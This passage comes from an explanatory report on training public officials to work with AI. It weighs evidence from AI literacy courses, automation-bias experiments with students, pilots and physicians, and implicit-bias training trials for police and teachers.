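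That last figure is useful to employers because no course can resolve the uncertainty it measures, and the agency itself has to tell staff what they may do. Officials who are unsure whether they may use a chatbot may also be unsure whether they may override an algorithmic score, although InnovateUS's figures cover only chatbot use.

Learners also often had a narrow idea of what the software could do. McCue (2026), in *NJSPL Co-Principal Investigator Gregory Porumbescu Co-Authors Report on Government Officials’ AI Use*, writes that less experienced officials thought mainly of drafting reports and summarising files. After the courses, learners, especially beginners, could better imagine practical uses. The report measured their confidence and intentions, not what they later did.

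Even the gain in confidence is hard to interpret, because there were far fewer surveys after the courses than before. Suppose 100 people start a course, and 60 rate their confidence at 4 out of 5 while 40 rate it at 2, for an average of 3.2. If the 40 less confident people drop out and nobody else's rating changes, the average rises to 4. InnovateUS can avoid this problem by comparing only people who answered both surveys. Its learners also chose to answer, and they do not represent American public employees in general.

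A smaller pilot in New York State used the same training. Government Technology, an American trade publication, reports that 87 per cent of participants had no earlier training and that overall confidence in using AI rose by 36 per cent. Participants also worked with an AI assistant during the pilot, so some of the increase may have come from using it rather than from the lessons.

Reboot Democracy presents the effect on everyday work and on residents as the next question to answer. It cites a Pennsylvania pilot whose 175 participants reported saving an average of 95 minutes on days when they used ChatGPT. People are not very good at estimating how much time they save, and a faster summary doesn't help if it leaves out the employer's letter.

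The article describes a child protection official in Victoria, Australia, who had no training in AI and used ChatGPT to help prepare a court report. The official entered private details about the family and did not notice that the draft played down signs of danger. One case cannot show that a course would have prevented this, but it shows what learners on a chatbot course should practise. They could compare a fluent draft with the original notes and look for facts it softened or left out. Learners' confidence would be a particularly misleading measure of this skill, since someone who trusted the draft would probably report high confidence.

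### Twenty hours in Brazil's Federal District

The Federal District's School of Government, which trains the district's officials, offers an AI course of five four-hour classes. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Gomes, 2026) describes the course and its use in two offices. The classes introduce AI and cover how to write instructions for it, the main platforms, its limits, risks and ethical issues, and its uses in public service. Learners attend lectures and practise in a computer room. Gomes considers 12 to 20 hours the best length because longer courses interfere with work and have more dropouts.

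Any official in the Federal District could enrol. The first office Gomes studied handles disciplinary cases in the health department, where many staff had trained in health rather than law. Suppose one of them must decide whether a nurse's absences justify an investigation. The official describes the legal question to a chatbot without giving the nurse's name or the case number. The chatbot, which the office has supplied with ten laws, regulations and manuals, suggests an outline. The official then adds the facts outside the chatbot and reviews the document, and the head of the office checks it before it goes out.

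This routine deals with both failures in the Australian case, because staff learn not to enter confidential details and two people check each document. Keeping the nurse's name out of the chatbot also prevents the name from affecting its output, although the official still knows whose case it is.

In 2024, the first year of the method, the average time to process a case in this office fell by 18.2 per cent, from 17.9 to 14.7 days. The number of documents per case stayed about the same. Gomes calculates that the office gained enough capacity for about 352 more cases.

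It processed 1,581 cases, 171 fewer than the year before. A lighter caseload can shorten queues even if nobody works differently. The average also includes days when a case is waiting, so cutting it does not free the same number of working days.

The second office examines contracts and spending at the economic development department and began using the method in 2025. Its average processing time fell from 34 to 17 days, while the number of cases rose from 256 to 336 and technical reports from 66 to 122. These figures are more impressive because a lighter caseload cannot explain them.

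But the course was only one of several changes. Gomes joined the office as an adviser, the staff got specialised chatbots for different kinds of case, and the office introduced written rules on using AI. Without a comparison to a similar office that had the tools but not the course, nobody can tell how much the course contributed. The evidence therefore doesn't establish the title's claim that lack of training is the main barrier to AI.

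Gomes was also not an independent evaluator, as he acknowledges. He designed the method, taught the course, managed both offices and signed the report that supplied the first office's figures. His superior signed the second office's report. The processing times come from the government's official case system, so others can check them. The first office's statement that nobody had reported any problem with AI is much weaker evidence, because a legal error that two reviewers missed would go unreported.

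The offices' figures come from real files, but they measure only speed and volume, not whether staff corrected wrong suggestions or treated the people in their cases equally. A nurse under investigation benefits from a quick answer only if it is right. The increase in technical reports is also hard to judge, because drafting software makes them easier to produce whether or not anyone needs them.

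### Time and evidence compared

The table below compares how much attention each course gives to discrimination and to overriding an output, and what evidence there is that the course works.

| Course | Length | Discrimination | Overriding an output | Evidence of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EquiTech material for public servants | 27 pages | Eight pages on bias and discrimination, five on responsibility and prevention | One point about stopping a system, none about disregarding a single output | None reported; aims at knowledge |
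| Council of Europe module | Four sets of questions and two test questions | The whole module, mainly through risk assessment and procurement | None in the questions or test | Knowledge, through a short test |
| InnovateUS course for individuals | Two self-paced parts | No separate part | No separate part | Confidence and intended use |
| Brazil's Federal District | 20 hours | No separate class; one four-hour class on limits, risks and ethics | No separate class; human review of drafts throughout | Real files, but only speed and volume |

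There is no evidence from any of these courses that officials became better at rejecting wrong outputs or at treating groups equally. The Brazilian course comes closest to the third level because Gomes followed the work of two offices for a year each. To reach that level, the offices could have kept the chatbots' drafts beside the final documents and asked an independent lawyer to check a sample. That would have shown which errors the staff corrected, missed or introduced.

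EquiTech teaches the more difficult subject and has much less evidence of results. The Estonian Unemployment Insurance Fund would be a good place to gather that evidence. It could give a course on OTT to half its counsellors, chosen at random, and to the others six months later. Meanwhile, it could compare the help that the two groups offered to clients with similar estimates, including women and men, and people with and without health restrictions. The Fund already holds data on clients' sex and health restrictions, so it could make these comparisons itself.

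## Trials of training and accountability against over-reliance

Since the 1990s, researchers have run controlled trials, mostly with students, pilots and physicians, to find out what helps people reject a system's wrong outputs. They give participants tasks with known answers and count the two errors that make up automation bias, which are following wrong advice (commission) and missing a problem the system did not signal (omission).

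### Warnings in a flight simulator

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes experiments with a simple flight simulator. Students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marker. Some had an automated aid that told them when to press. These students knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

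In the first experiment, half of the 80 students had the aid. It failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

But the aid was useful overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. The students who had the aid also underestimated it, guessing that it announced 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. They already believed it was fallible, so a trainer who told them only that would have told them nothing new. Errors were more common among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges.

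Skitka then tested three briefings on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some learned that they could check the aid against the gauges, and others that they must. The rest also heard about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Of the aid's six wrong instructions, students who could check followed 3.84 on average and students who had to check followed 3.31, a difference that may be due to chance. Those who heard about the errors followed 2.59, significantly fewer than either other group. Explaining the errors people make when they don't check was apparently more useful than ordering them to check.

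The explanation did not reduce omission errors. When the aid misses an event, nothing appears on the screen to remind someone of the warning, as a wrong instruction can. In a benefits office, a flag on Haddad's claim could remind the caseworker to be careful, but nothing would do so if a forged tenancy agreement came in with an unflagged claim.

Skitka also added the word "Verify" to every instruction for half the students and tested the effect of a second crew member, but neither made a measurable difference. The second person had arithmetic problems to solve and watched the same aid, so a second check might still help if it is done by a colleague who has time and has not seen the output.

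Even students who had heard about the errors followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions. They took the test straight after a short practice session, so the experiment did not test whether they would remember the warning a month later.

### Practice with a failing system

People may take the risk of an automated aid failing more seriously if they have experienced such a failure. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. At the Berlin Institute of Technology, 24 people supervised a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced faults for which the aid raised no alarm, while the others only heard that it might fail.

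Participants who had experienced missed alarms later monitored the system more closely and made fewer omission errors. However, they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than other participants did, and they made about as many commission errors. They had apparently learned to distrust only the function that had failed. In a related experiment at the same laboratory, trainees who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but some still followed a wrong one.

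With only 24 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on commission errors. Still, its pattern is the reverse of Skitka's, where a verbal warning reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Caseworkers therefore need to practise both rejecting false fraud flags and finding forged documents in unflagged claims, because training in only the first may not improve the second.

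### Having to answer for a decision

If people make more errors when they feel that a machine has taken over responsibility, holding them accountable might help. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested this with airline pilots in a simulator and found that making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may not have caused this difference, because conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more.

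In a study published in 2000, Skitka and two colleagues had better results with students. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Perhaps the pilots already felt as accountable as the researchers could make them, because they are responsible for passengers' lives at work. If so, requiring officials to give reasons for their decisions would help most in offices that don't already do so.

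Over-reliance also depends on what officials have to answer for. A caseworker who has to explain why she closed only 20 files today has a reason to accept outputs quickly. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) reports that ethicists also worry that officials will over-rely on an algorithm if they expect punishment for departing from its recommendation. The Polish job centres gave counsellors the same incentive to accept the algorithm's output by demanding a written justification only when they changed a profile.

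In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat describe a planned test that is closer to public administration. They would repeat their experiment on which teacher to dismiss, but make some participants, chosen at random, accountable before they decide. They predicted that these participants would be less inclined to follow advice just because it matched a stereotype. They do not appear to have published the results. Because the task has no correct answer, even a positive result would show only that accountability made people more even-handed, not that it helped them recognise wrong advice.

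### Physicians after 20 hours of training

The simulator studies tested brief instructions and practice sessions. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a much longer course. Its 20 hours covered what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

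Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. The researchers randomly chose 22 physicians and inserted errors into three of their six suggestions. These physicians scored 73.3 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for those who had the original suggestions. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the three unaltered suggestions helped both groups equally, the gap on the other three cases would have been about 28 points.

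According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably even larger.

The trial shows that 20 hours of training is not enough to make wrong advice harmless, but it does not show that the training failed. Every participant had taken the course, and physicians without it might have scored much lower than 73.3 per cent. The trial also had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so part of the gap between the two groups may reflect help from correct suggestions rather than harm from wrong ones.

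Medical experience also gives only partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports on the experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. This is a reason for agencies to teach new caseworkers how to read payslips and tenancy agreements as well as how the software works.

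*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians again diagnosed six cases, with three wrong suggestions among them. Half saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. The researchers calculated these ratings from three language models. Physicians who saw the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

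A light that changes from case to case shows people which cases need more of their time, which Skitka's permanent "Verify" could not do. But the light is also an algorithmic output. If all three models are wrong about the same case, a physician sees a green light beside a wrong diagnosis and may trust that diagnosis more than she would have without the light. Staff who use such a light would need to practise on cases where it is wrong.

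### Cadets and civilians

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the most encouraging recent comparison. It compared 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, which trains army officers, with 702 civilians from nine countries who were also aged 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. They had seven or ten seconds for each picture. They gave an answer, usually received advice from what they believed was an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers measured over-reliance in the five easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the advice.

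Cadets followed the AI's advice and switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds that included advice, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. In rounds with wrong advice, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

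Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and lessons on AI may explain the gap, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. West Point cadets were selected by the academy, not randomly assigned to it, and they expect to make life-or-death decisions with such systems. They also took the survey in 2025, while the public took it in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

The groups also differed in skill at the task. In practice rounds without advice, cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and civilians 52 per cent, about the rate expected from guessing. People who are guessing have little reason to prefer their own answer to someone else's. The statistical analysis allowed for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. To isolate the effect of training, the academy could choose half of a year's cadets at random to take a course on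 AI, then test the whole year before the other half takes it.

The study also reports that cadets and civilians rejected good advice at similar rates (44.4 and 45.1 per cent of rounds), but these figures are probably misleading. They are based on 2,108 rounds, almost exactly the number expected if every easier round with AI advice was included (938 people, five rounds each, with AI advice in about four ninths of them). Many participants must already have given the answer that the algorithm then recommended, and the count seems to treat them as having rejected the advice because they did not change their answer. The figures are therefore of little use for judging whether cadets were too sceptical.

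Cadets changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when they read that testing was still under way. The description made little difference to civilians. Paying attention to testing would be useful in a real office if the supplier described it honestly. In the experiment, however, the researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so the description did not help anyone spot a wrong answer.

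### Guessing dots with a biased adviser

None of these trials told people after each case whether they had been right to follow the advice. Researchers at ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, and two other institutions tested whether such feedback helps. In Biermann, Horton and Walter's *Advised by an Algorithm* (2025), Americans recruited online had 60 seconds, too little time to count, to guess how many dots were in a picture. The pictures had between 942 and 3,084 dots. Participants then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their guess. They did this 16 times and received small payments for accuracy.

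The algorithm counted the dots in three small areas of the picture and scaled up the count to estimate the total. It always chose areas near the edge, and the dots were denser in the middle, so its estimates were much too low. The researchers randomly assigned 1,263 participants to four groups. One group received no help. Another saw which areas the algorithm had counted and read an explanation of how it worked. A third learned the correct number after each round, and the last received both kinds of help.

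Participants without help never learned to ignore the algorithm. *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2022), an earlier paper on the experiment, reports that in all 16 rounds these participants' revised guesses were on average closer to the algorithm's estimate than their first guesses. The paper argues that algorithmic advice can be a credence good, which is something whose quality people cannot judge even after using it, such as a repair deep inside a car engine.

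The explanation made people follow the algorithm less, but it did not make their guesses more accurate and may have made them worse. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023), a policy paper based on the experiment, concludes that spotting poor advice and correcting it are separate skills. A participant could see that the algorithm ignored the crowded middle of the picture and still not know how many dots to add.

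Following the algorithm was also more sensible than it looks, because in 14 of the 16 rounds its estimate was on average better than the first guess of people without help. Suppose a picture contains 2,000 dots, a participant guesses 700 and the algorithm says 1,300. If she moves to 1,200, she follows biased advice but cuts her error from 1,300 to 800. Similarly, whether an official should disregard a fraud score that is often wrong depends on how good her judgement would be without it.

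Feedback improved people's guesses. They followed the algorithm less, and their guesses were now better than its estimates in 14 of the 16 rounds. An opinion article on the experiment in The Parliament Magazine mentions that explanation and repetition failed but leaves out this result, which is the most useful one for trainers.

It is less certain how far the benefit would carry over to an office. Part of the improvement probably came from the correct answers giving participants a new reference point, rather than from a better understanding of the algorithm. Someone who learns that the last picture had 2,000 dots can judge that the next one has about half as many and answer 1,000. Haddad's caseworker could not judge Haddad's honesty by learning that the previous claimant was honest.

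Adding an explanation to the feedback removed the benefit, as people who received both did no better than people who received neither. Another 302 participants also received both, but every second picture they saw had evenly spread dots, which made the algorithm accurate. They followed its advice more closely on those pictures than on the ones it misjudged. People can therefore become selective about a tool instead of abandoning it, provided they can recognise the cases it handles badly. For a fraud model, a trainer could point to a visible sign of these cases, such as two employers or a double payment in one month.

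### Four methods compared

The table compares four methods an agency could use. None of the trials above tested officials on benefit claims or followed people for months after a course.

| Method | How it should work | Evidence | Time | Risk of rejecting good advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling people about the risk | They look for contrary evidence before following an output | Students followed fewer wrong instructions but missed as many unannounced events | Minutes | Unknown, and probably higher if people hear only about failures |
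| Practising on planted errors with feedback | They learn where the tool fails and how good their own judgement is | Experience of missed alarms reduced omission errors; feedback improved dot guesses | Hours, plus preparing the cases | Lower if most practice outputs are right, as at work |
| Deciding before seeing the output | They form a view that the output has not influenced | Everyone did this in the dot and aircraft experiments, so neither measured its effect | A few minutes per case | Some people may cling to their first answer |
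| Having to justify the decision | They check more carefully because they expect questions | Reduced errors among students, with no significant effect on pilots | A few minutes per case | Higher if only acceptances need reasons |

Telling people about the risk costs so little that every agency should do it, but the benefit can be lost if they also start rejecting correct outputs. In Skitka's experiment, explaining the risk to students reduced the share of wrong instructions they followed from 64 to 43 per cent. If a warning had the same effect on caseworkers whose software produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, they would reject about ten more of the wrong ones. If it also led them to reject 11 more of the 950 correct ones, they would make more mistakes than before. Skitka does not report whether the students also ignored more correct instructions. The Joint Research Centre's experiment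 could not measure the effect of its warning because every user of the discriminatory system read it.

An agency may still accept that trade-off. If accepting a wrong output costs an honest tenant her rent money, while rejecting a correct one means the agency pays a doubtful claim for another month, preventing ten of the first mistakes could be worth making 11 of the second. But managers should decide this openly and tell caseworkers, rather than let it depend on the tone of a training video.

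Of the four methods, practice on planted errors has the strongest case for a larger share of training time, because only it can show caseworkers which of their own judgements were wrong. Caseworkers rarely get this feedback on live claims, but trainers can provide it by using closed files with known outcomes. Trainers can also include correct outputs, so that a caseworker who rejects everything scores poorly.

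Deciding first is hard to arrange when a caseworker receives only flagged claims, because she knows before opening a file that the software has flagged it. The agency would have to mix in unflagged claims and hide the flags until she had recorded a provisional decision. This would also give her practice at finding problems the software had missed. However, people in the dot experiment made their own guess first and still moved towards the algorithm every time, so deciding first is unlikely to be enough without feedback on which answer was better.

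Methods that add work to every case soon take up a lot of staff time. For a caseworker who reviews ten claims a day on 220 days a year, spending two extra minutes per claim to record a provisional decision would take 73 hours a year, and spending three minutes to write down her reasons would take 110 hours. A half-day exercise takes four hours. Most agencies could find time to use the slower methods only on a sample, perhaps one claim in ten.

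The caseworker should have to justify a sample of her decisions, including those where she accepted the output as well as those where she overrode it. She should know this before she decides, because people who are unexpectedly asked for reasons mainly give excuses. If a colleague might ask her about any claim, she has a reason to open the letter from Haddad's employer whether or not she expects to suspend the payment.

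## Trials of training against biased treatment

A caseworker who opens every letter can still treat people unequally, for example by phoning Berg to hear his side but suspending Leila Haddad's rent money without a call. Many employers run courses that aim to prevent this by making staff aware of their own prejudices. Researchers have tested such courses mostly on students, teachers and police officers who were not using AI. An officer who is biased in whom he searches may also be biased in whose risk score he doubts, but the researchers did not test this.

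### Awareness, law and procedure

A course can make Haddad's caseworker aware that she may unintentionally distrust people with foreign surnames. It can teach her discrimination law, as EquiTech's material for Estonian officials does, or a procedure for finding unequal treatment in files and data. For example, she and her manager might take every claim that scored between 70 and 80 last year and check which claimants the office phoned before it stopped their money.

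Trainers often teach bias awareness and discrimination law in a single day. Neither can replace counting outcomes for each group, because individual case files rarely show how an office treats a group as a whole.

### Bias scores and behaviour

Most of the research concerns awareness, particularly of implicit bias, an automatic association that may influence even people who consciously reject it. Psychologists usually measure it with the Implicit Association Test, which times people as they sort words. In *Revealing Stereotypes*, Alesina, Carlana and colleagues had Italian teachers sort names such as Fatima and Francesca and adjectives such as "smart" and "lazy". Teachers got a higher bias score if they were slower when immigrant names shared a side of the screen with the positive adjectives.

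*A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. Nearly two thirds of the samples concerned relations between groups, and the rest covered subjects such as health. The studies tested many exercises, so the researchers also used indirect comparisons. If some studies compare exercise A with no exercise and others compare A with B, researchers can estimate how B compares with no exercise.

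Some exercises lowered bias scores slightly. Giving people a goal of being less biased had one of the largest effects, at 0.29 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average participant would score lower than about 61 per cent of people who had done no exercise, compared with 50 per cent if the exercise had no effect. Effects on behaviour were smaller still, at 0.10 standard deviations, or about 54 per cent, for exercises that tried to weaken the associations directly.

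Forscher and colleagues also found no evidence that changes in bias scores caused changes in behaviour. Only 63 samples had the data for this analysis, and imprecise measures could have hidden a link. Even so, an agency will learn very little about how its staff treat claimants by retesting their implicit bias after a course.

The analysis provides less evidence about long courses for experienced officials. In 82 per cent of the samples, all the participants were university students. Only 16.5 per cent of samples included any measure of behaviour, 7 per cent followed people over time, and 3 per cent involved more than one session. Forscher and colleagues cite a separate series of studies in which nine exercises lowered scores immediately but had little or no effect days later.

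### One day of training in New York

A CBS News survey found that 105 of 109 American police departments offered implicit-bias training. New York's department began a one-day course for its 36,000 officers in February 2018. Instructors taught officers how bias works and gave them five strategies for managing it. *The Impacts of Implicit Bias Awareness Training in the NYPD* (Worden, McLean and colleagues, 2020) evaluated the course.

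The researchers surveyed some classes before the one-day course and others after it, depending on whether the date was even or odd, and 7,540 officers responded. Among those surveyed before the course, 33 per cent agreed that stereotypes could influence how they dealt with people without their noticing, compared with 55 per cent of those surveyed afterwards. The course had fairly small effects on attitudes.

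The course may also have taught some officers a harmful lesson. The share who agreed that it is appropriate to base a decision on a partly factual stereotype rose from 14 to 24 per cent. More officers also understood after the course that stereotypes often have some basis in fact, and a few may have wrongly concluded that this justifies acting on them. Haddad's caseworker would make the same mistake if she learned that fraud was more common in Haddad's postcode and treated that as evidence against Haddad.

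The department let the researchers randomise the order in which groups of police commands were trained, so that they could compare officers who had taken the course with officers still waiting for it. The researchers examined records of stops, frisks, searches, arrests, summonses and use of force, and found too little evidence to conclude that racial and ethnic gaps had narrowed. Worden, Najdowski and colleagues later published this part of the evaluation as *Implicit Bias Training for Police*. It covers 14,471 officers, and none of the estimated effects was statistically significant.

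One reason may be that many officers did not use what they had learned. In a survey 2 to 13 months after the course, 42 per cent of respondents said they had not tried to apply it in the past month, 31 per cent had tried sometimes and 27 per cent frequently. Only a tenth of officers responded, and they seem to have been more sceptical about discrimination than their colleagues, so actual use may have been higher.

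A real effect could also have been too small to detect. For example, officers' own biases might cause a quarter of the racial gap in stops, and the strategies might remove half of that bias in officers who use them frequently and a quarter in those who use them sometimes. Given the proportions of frequent and occasional users in the survey, the gap would then shrink by about 5 per cent. The trial could easily have missed such a change, especially as the department was introducing court-ordered reforms at the same time. But the results are equally consistent with no effect, and Worden and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that implicit bias causes these gaps.

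### What officers reported a month later

Lai and Lisnek (2023), in *The Impact of Implicit-Bias-Oriented Diversity Training on Police Officers’ Beliefs*, studied a different one-day course, which the Anti-Defamation League, an American anti-discrimination organisation, ran for police departments across the country. They surveyed 3,764 officers before and immediately after 251 sessions. After the training, officers knew more about bias, were more concerned about it and were more willing to act against it.

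A month after the course, the officers still knew more, but their concern had returned to its earlier level, and they reported using the strategies less often than before it. Washington University in St. Louis' *Commonly used police diversity training unlikely to change officers’ behavior, study finds* (2023) notes that Lai considers the course one of the best available. It lasts a full day, while many others take one to three hours.

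The evidence about that month is much weaker than the overall sample size suggests. According to Young (2023), in *Implicit bias training has little effect on police officers' behaviour*, only 300 usable surveys came from the later date, and only 53 of those were from officers who had also completed both earlier surveys. The study also relied on officers' own reports rather than records of whom they stopped. Lai and Lisnek acknowledge that the course may have shown officers that they had not been using the strategies properly, which would lower their self-ratings even if their conduct had not changed.

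Self-reports can also overstate a course's effect. *Self-reported impacts one year after a brief health equity/implicit bias course* followed up 119 clinicians who taught at medical institutions. Of the 56 who replied, 42 (75 per cent) said the course had affected their teaching or practice. If it had affected none of the 63 who did not reply, the figure would be 35 per cent. Nobody checked how the clinicians treated patients.

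### Teaching officers the law

The closest thing to a test of legal knowledge took place in England. The College of Policing, which sets standards for police training, worked with the Equality and Human Rights Commission on a one-day course about stopping and searching people. The course covered search law, unconscious bias and fair treatment during an encounter. Six forces piloted it from August to October 2015, according to Giacomantonio, Jonathan-Zamir and colleagues (2016), in *College of Policing Stop and Search Training Experiment*. The College of Policing's *Evaluation of police stop and search training* reports that researchers randomly assigned about half of the 1,323 officers in the sample to the course.

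Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Can police training reduce ethnic/racial disparities in stop and search*, report that trained officers surveyed after the training knew the rules better, gave less support to ethnic stereotyping, and said they would search fewer of the people in written scenarios. Some of these effects lasted three months. But police records showed no clear change in how many people the officers searched, how strong their grounds were, or the ethnic pattern of their searches.

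Even untrained officers showed no bias against Black people in the scenarios. Perhaps they had none, but people may also answer a survey more carefully than they act on the street. An agency that tests its caseworkers only on written cases with surnames that obviously signal ethnicity could get similarly reassuring results.

This trial provides little evidence about teaching discrimination law. The course taught officers when the law lets them search someone, but not how to tell direct from indirect discrimination. The same course covered bias, so the researchers could not separate the effects of the legal material from those of the bias material. The forces also taught the course in quite different ways. None of the police or teacher trials isolated the effect of teaching discrimination law.

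### Practice in finding other explanations

The most encouraging police trial involved a course that did not focus on race. In *A Cognitive View of Policing*, Dube, MacArthur and Shah (2023) worked with the Chicago police to teach officers to consider more than one explanation for what they see. In one example, a teenager throws a bottle into the street and runs when an officer shouts. The officer may assume the teenager is guilty of something worse, but the teenager may just be scared.

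*A Cognitive Training to Improve Police Decision-Making* (2025), a summary by J-PAL, an international network of researchers who run randomised trials, describes a police course of four four-hour sessions. The sessions took place over several weeks so that officers could try the ideas at work and discuss them at the next session. Officers also practised with life-size simulations and then discussed which assumptions had misled them. The researchers randomly assigned 1,059 officers to this course, while another 1,011 took various other courses.

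The table shows results from police records for the first four months. Discretionary arrests are arrests for offences such as disorderly conduct, where the officer could have handled the situation differently.

| Incidents per 1,000 officers per month | Other courses | Chicago decision course |
|---|---|---|
| Use of non-lethal force | 38.1 | 29.3 |
| All discretionary arrests | 36.9 | 28.4 |
| Discretionary arrests of Black people | 31.3 | 22.4 |
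| Discretionary arrests of everyone else | 5.6 | 6.0 |

The last row is the total minus arrests of Black people. The whole fall in discretionary arrests was among Black people, although everyone else accounted for only about two dozen arrests in each trial group. Across all types of arrest, trained officers arrested 11 per cent fewer Black people, with no corresponding change for other people. The fall in use of force is less certain because it was significant only at the lenient 10 per cent threshold.

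The effects appeared to fade over the following year, though the later estimates are too imprecise to show when. Dube and colleagues suggest refresher courses. They also argue that stopping biased attitudes from influencing decisions may be more effective than trying to change the attitudes. Their trial fits this idea but does not prove it, because no group took an implicit-bias course of the same length, and sixteen hours of practice might have worked better than eight hours of lessons on almost any subject.

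Brief reminders seem to have less effect. In *What happened and what proves you wrong*, an experiment with police professionals, short prompts to look for contrary evidence did not directly reduce bias in how participants assessed a case, but they did make the investigative steps participants proposed more objective.

Simulations have also shown some promise in training about bias itself. James (2022) compared classroom lessons with simulator training, following about 400 patrol officers for around three years. Discrimination complaints against officers who did both fell from 21 to 11. A change that large could occur by chance about one time in nine. Washington State University's *Test of police implicit bias training shows modest improvement in WSU-led study* describes the effects as small and in need of confirmation.

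### Telling teachers their own scores

Making people aware of bias can change their real decisions, at least when they learn about their own bias just before deciding. Alesina and colleagues tested more than 1,300 teachers in about 100 Italian schools for implicit bias against immigrants. Teachers in a randomly chosen half of the schools could learn their scores shortly before they gave end-of-semester grades, while the rest could learn theirs only afterwards.

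Early feedback reduced the grade gap between native and immigrant pupils by 0.35 points on a scale from 3 to 10. It also cut the failure rate among immigrant pupils by about 6 percentage points. This is better evidence than a survey because the grades were real and the comparison group was chosen at random.

After the feedback, immigrant pupils' grades rose by 0.2 points, but native pupils' grades fell by 0.15. Some teachers may have overcorrected, as the Dutch civil servants may have done for the teacher called El Amrani. In earlier end-of-year grades, immigrant pupils had received between 0.10 and 0.14 points less than natives with similar results in tests that others had marked blind. Converted to end-of-year grades, the effect of the feedback was about 0.23 points, which is larger than that gap. This does not prove that teachers overcorrected, because the conversion is rough and blind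 tests do not measure everything that teachers can fairly reward. Still, a trainer should check whether staff have become more accurate about everyone, not just more generous to one group.

In a second experiment, about 200 other teachers all read a general message about bias against immigrants, and half also learned their own scores. A few weeks later they graded ten tests to which the researchers had randomly attached native or immigrant names. On average, learning their scores made no difference. However, the most biased teachers reduced their grading gap when they learned their scores, but not when they read only the message. Because every teacher read the message, the experiment could not show whether the message alone had any effect.

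### Symbolism and resentment

Critics argue that awareness courses let organisations appear to act while changing little. In Neuroscience News' *Research questions link between unconscious bias and behavior*, Forscher says that changing people's bias scores offers "an individualistic, easy solution", and that the research is not ready to guide policy. The New York case supports this criticism, because a course cannot be judged a failure for leaving behaviour unchanged if changing it was never an objective. Worden and colleagues write that neither the police department nor the training company had named a change in officers' behaviour as an objective.

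A second criticism is that people resent being told they are prejudiced and may behave worse. Alesina and colleagues cite studies in which people did react defensively to their own bias scores, for example by doubting the test, but the teachers in their own study changed their grading in the intended direction. In New York, about 70 per cent of officers said they understood implicit bias better after the course, and the researchers found no sign that it had widened enforcement gaps. Resentful officers may have been less likely to answer the surveys, but they could not opt out of the enforcement records. These studies therefore support the criticism that training is symbolic more than the fear of a backlash.

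Defenders of training reply that it needs to address specific decisions and that managers need to reinforce it. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Diversity Training*, Lai recommends identifying the daily tasks in which officers may discriminate and giving officers "super-tailored strategies" for them. He also wants managers to include the lessons in job evaluations.

This is sensible, but neither element is enough by itself. The English course dealt with one specific decision, yet the records did not change. In New York, a quarter of the sergeants who answered a survey said they had intervened with an officer over possible bias, and more than half said they raised the subject at roll calls, but the researchers found no reduction in racial gaps. Only a minority of sergeants chose to respond, so supervision across the department may have been weaker than their answers suggest.

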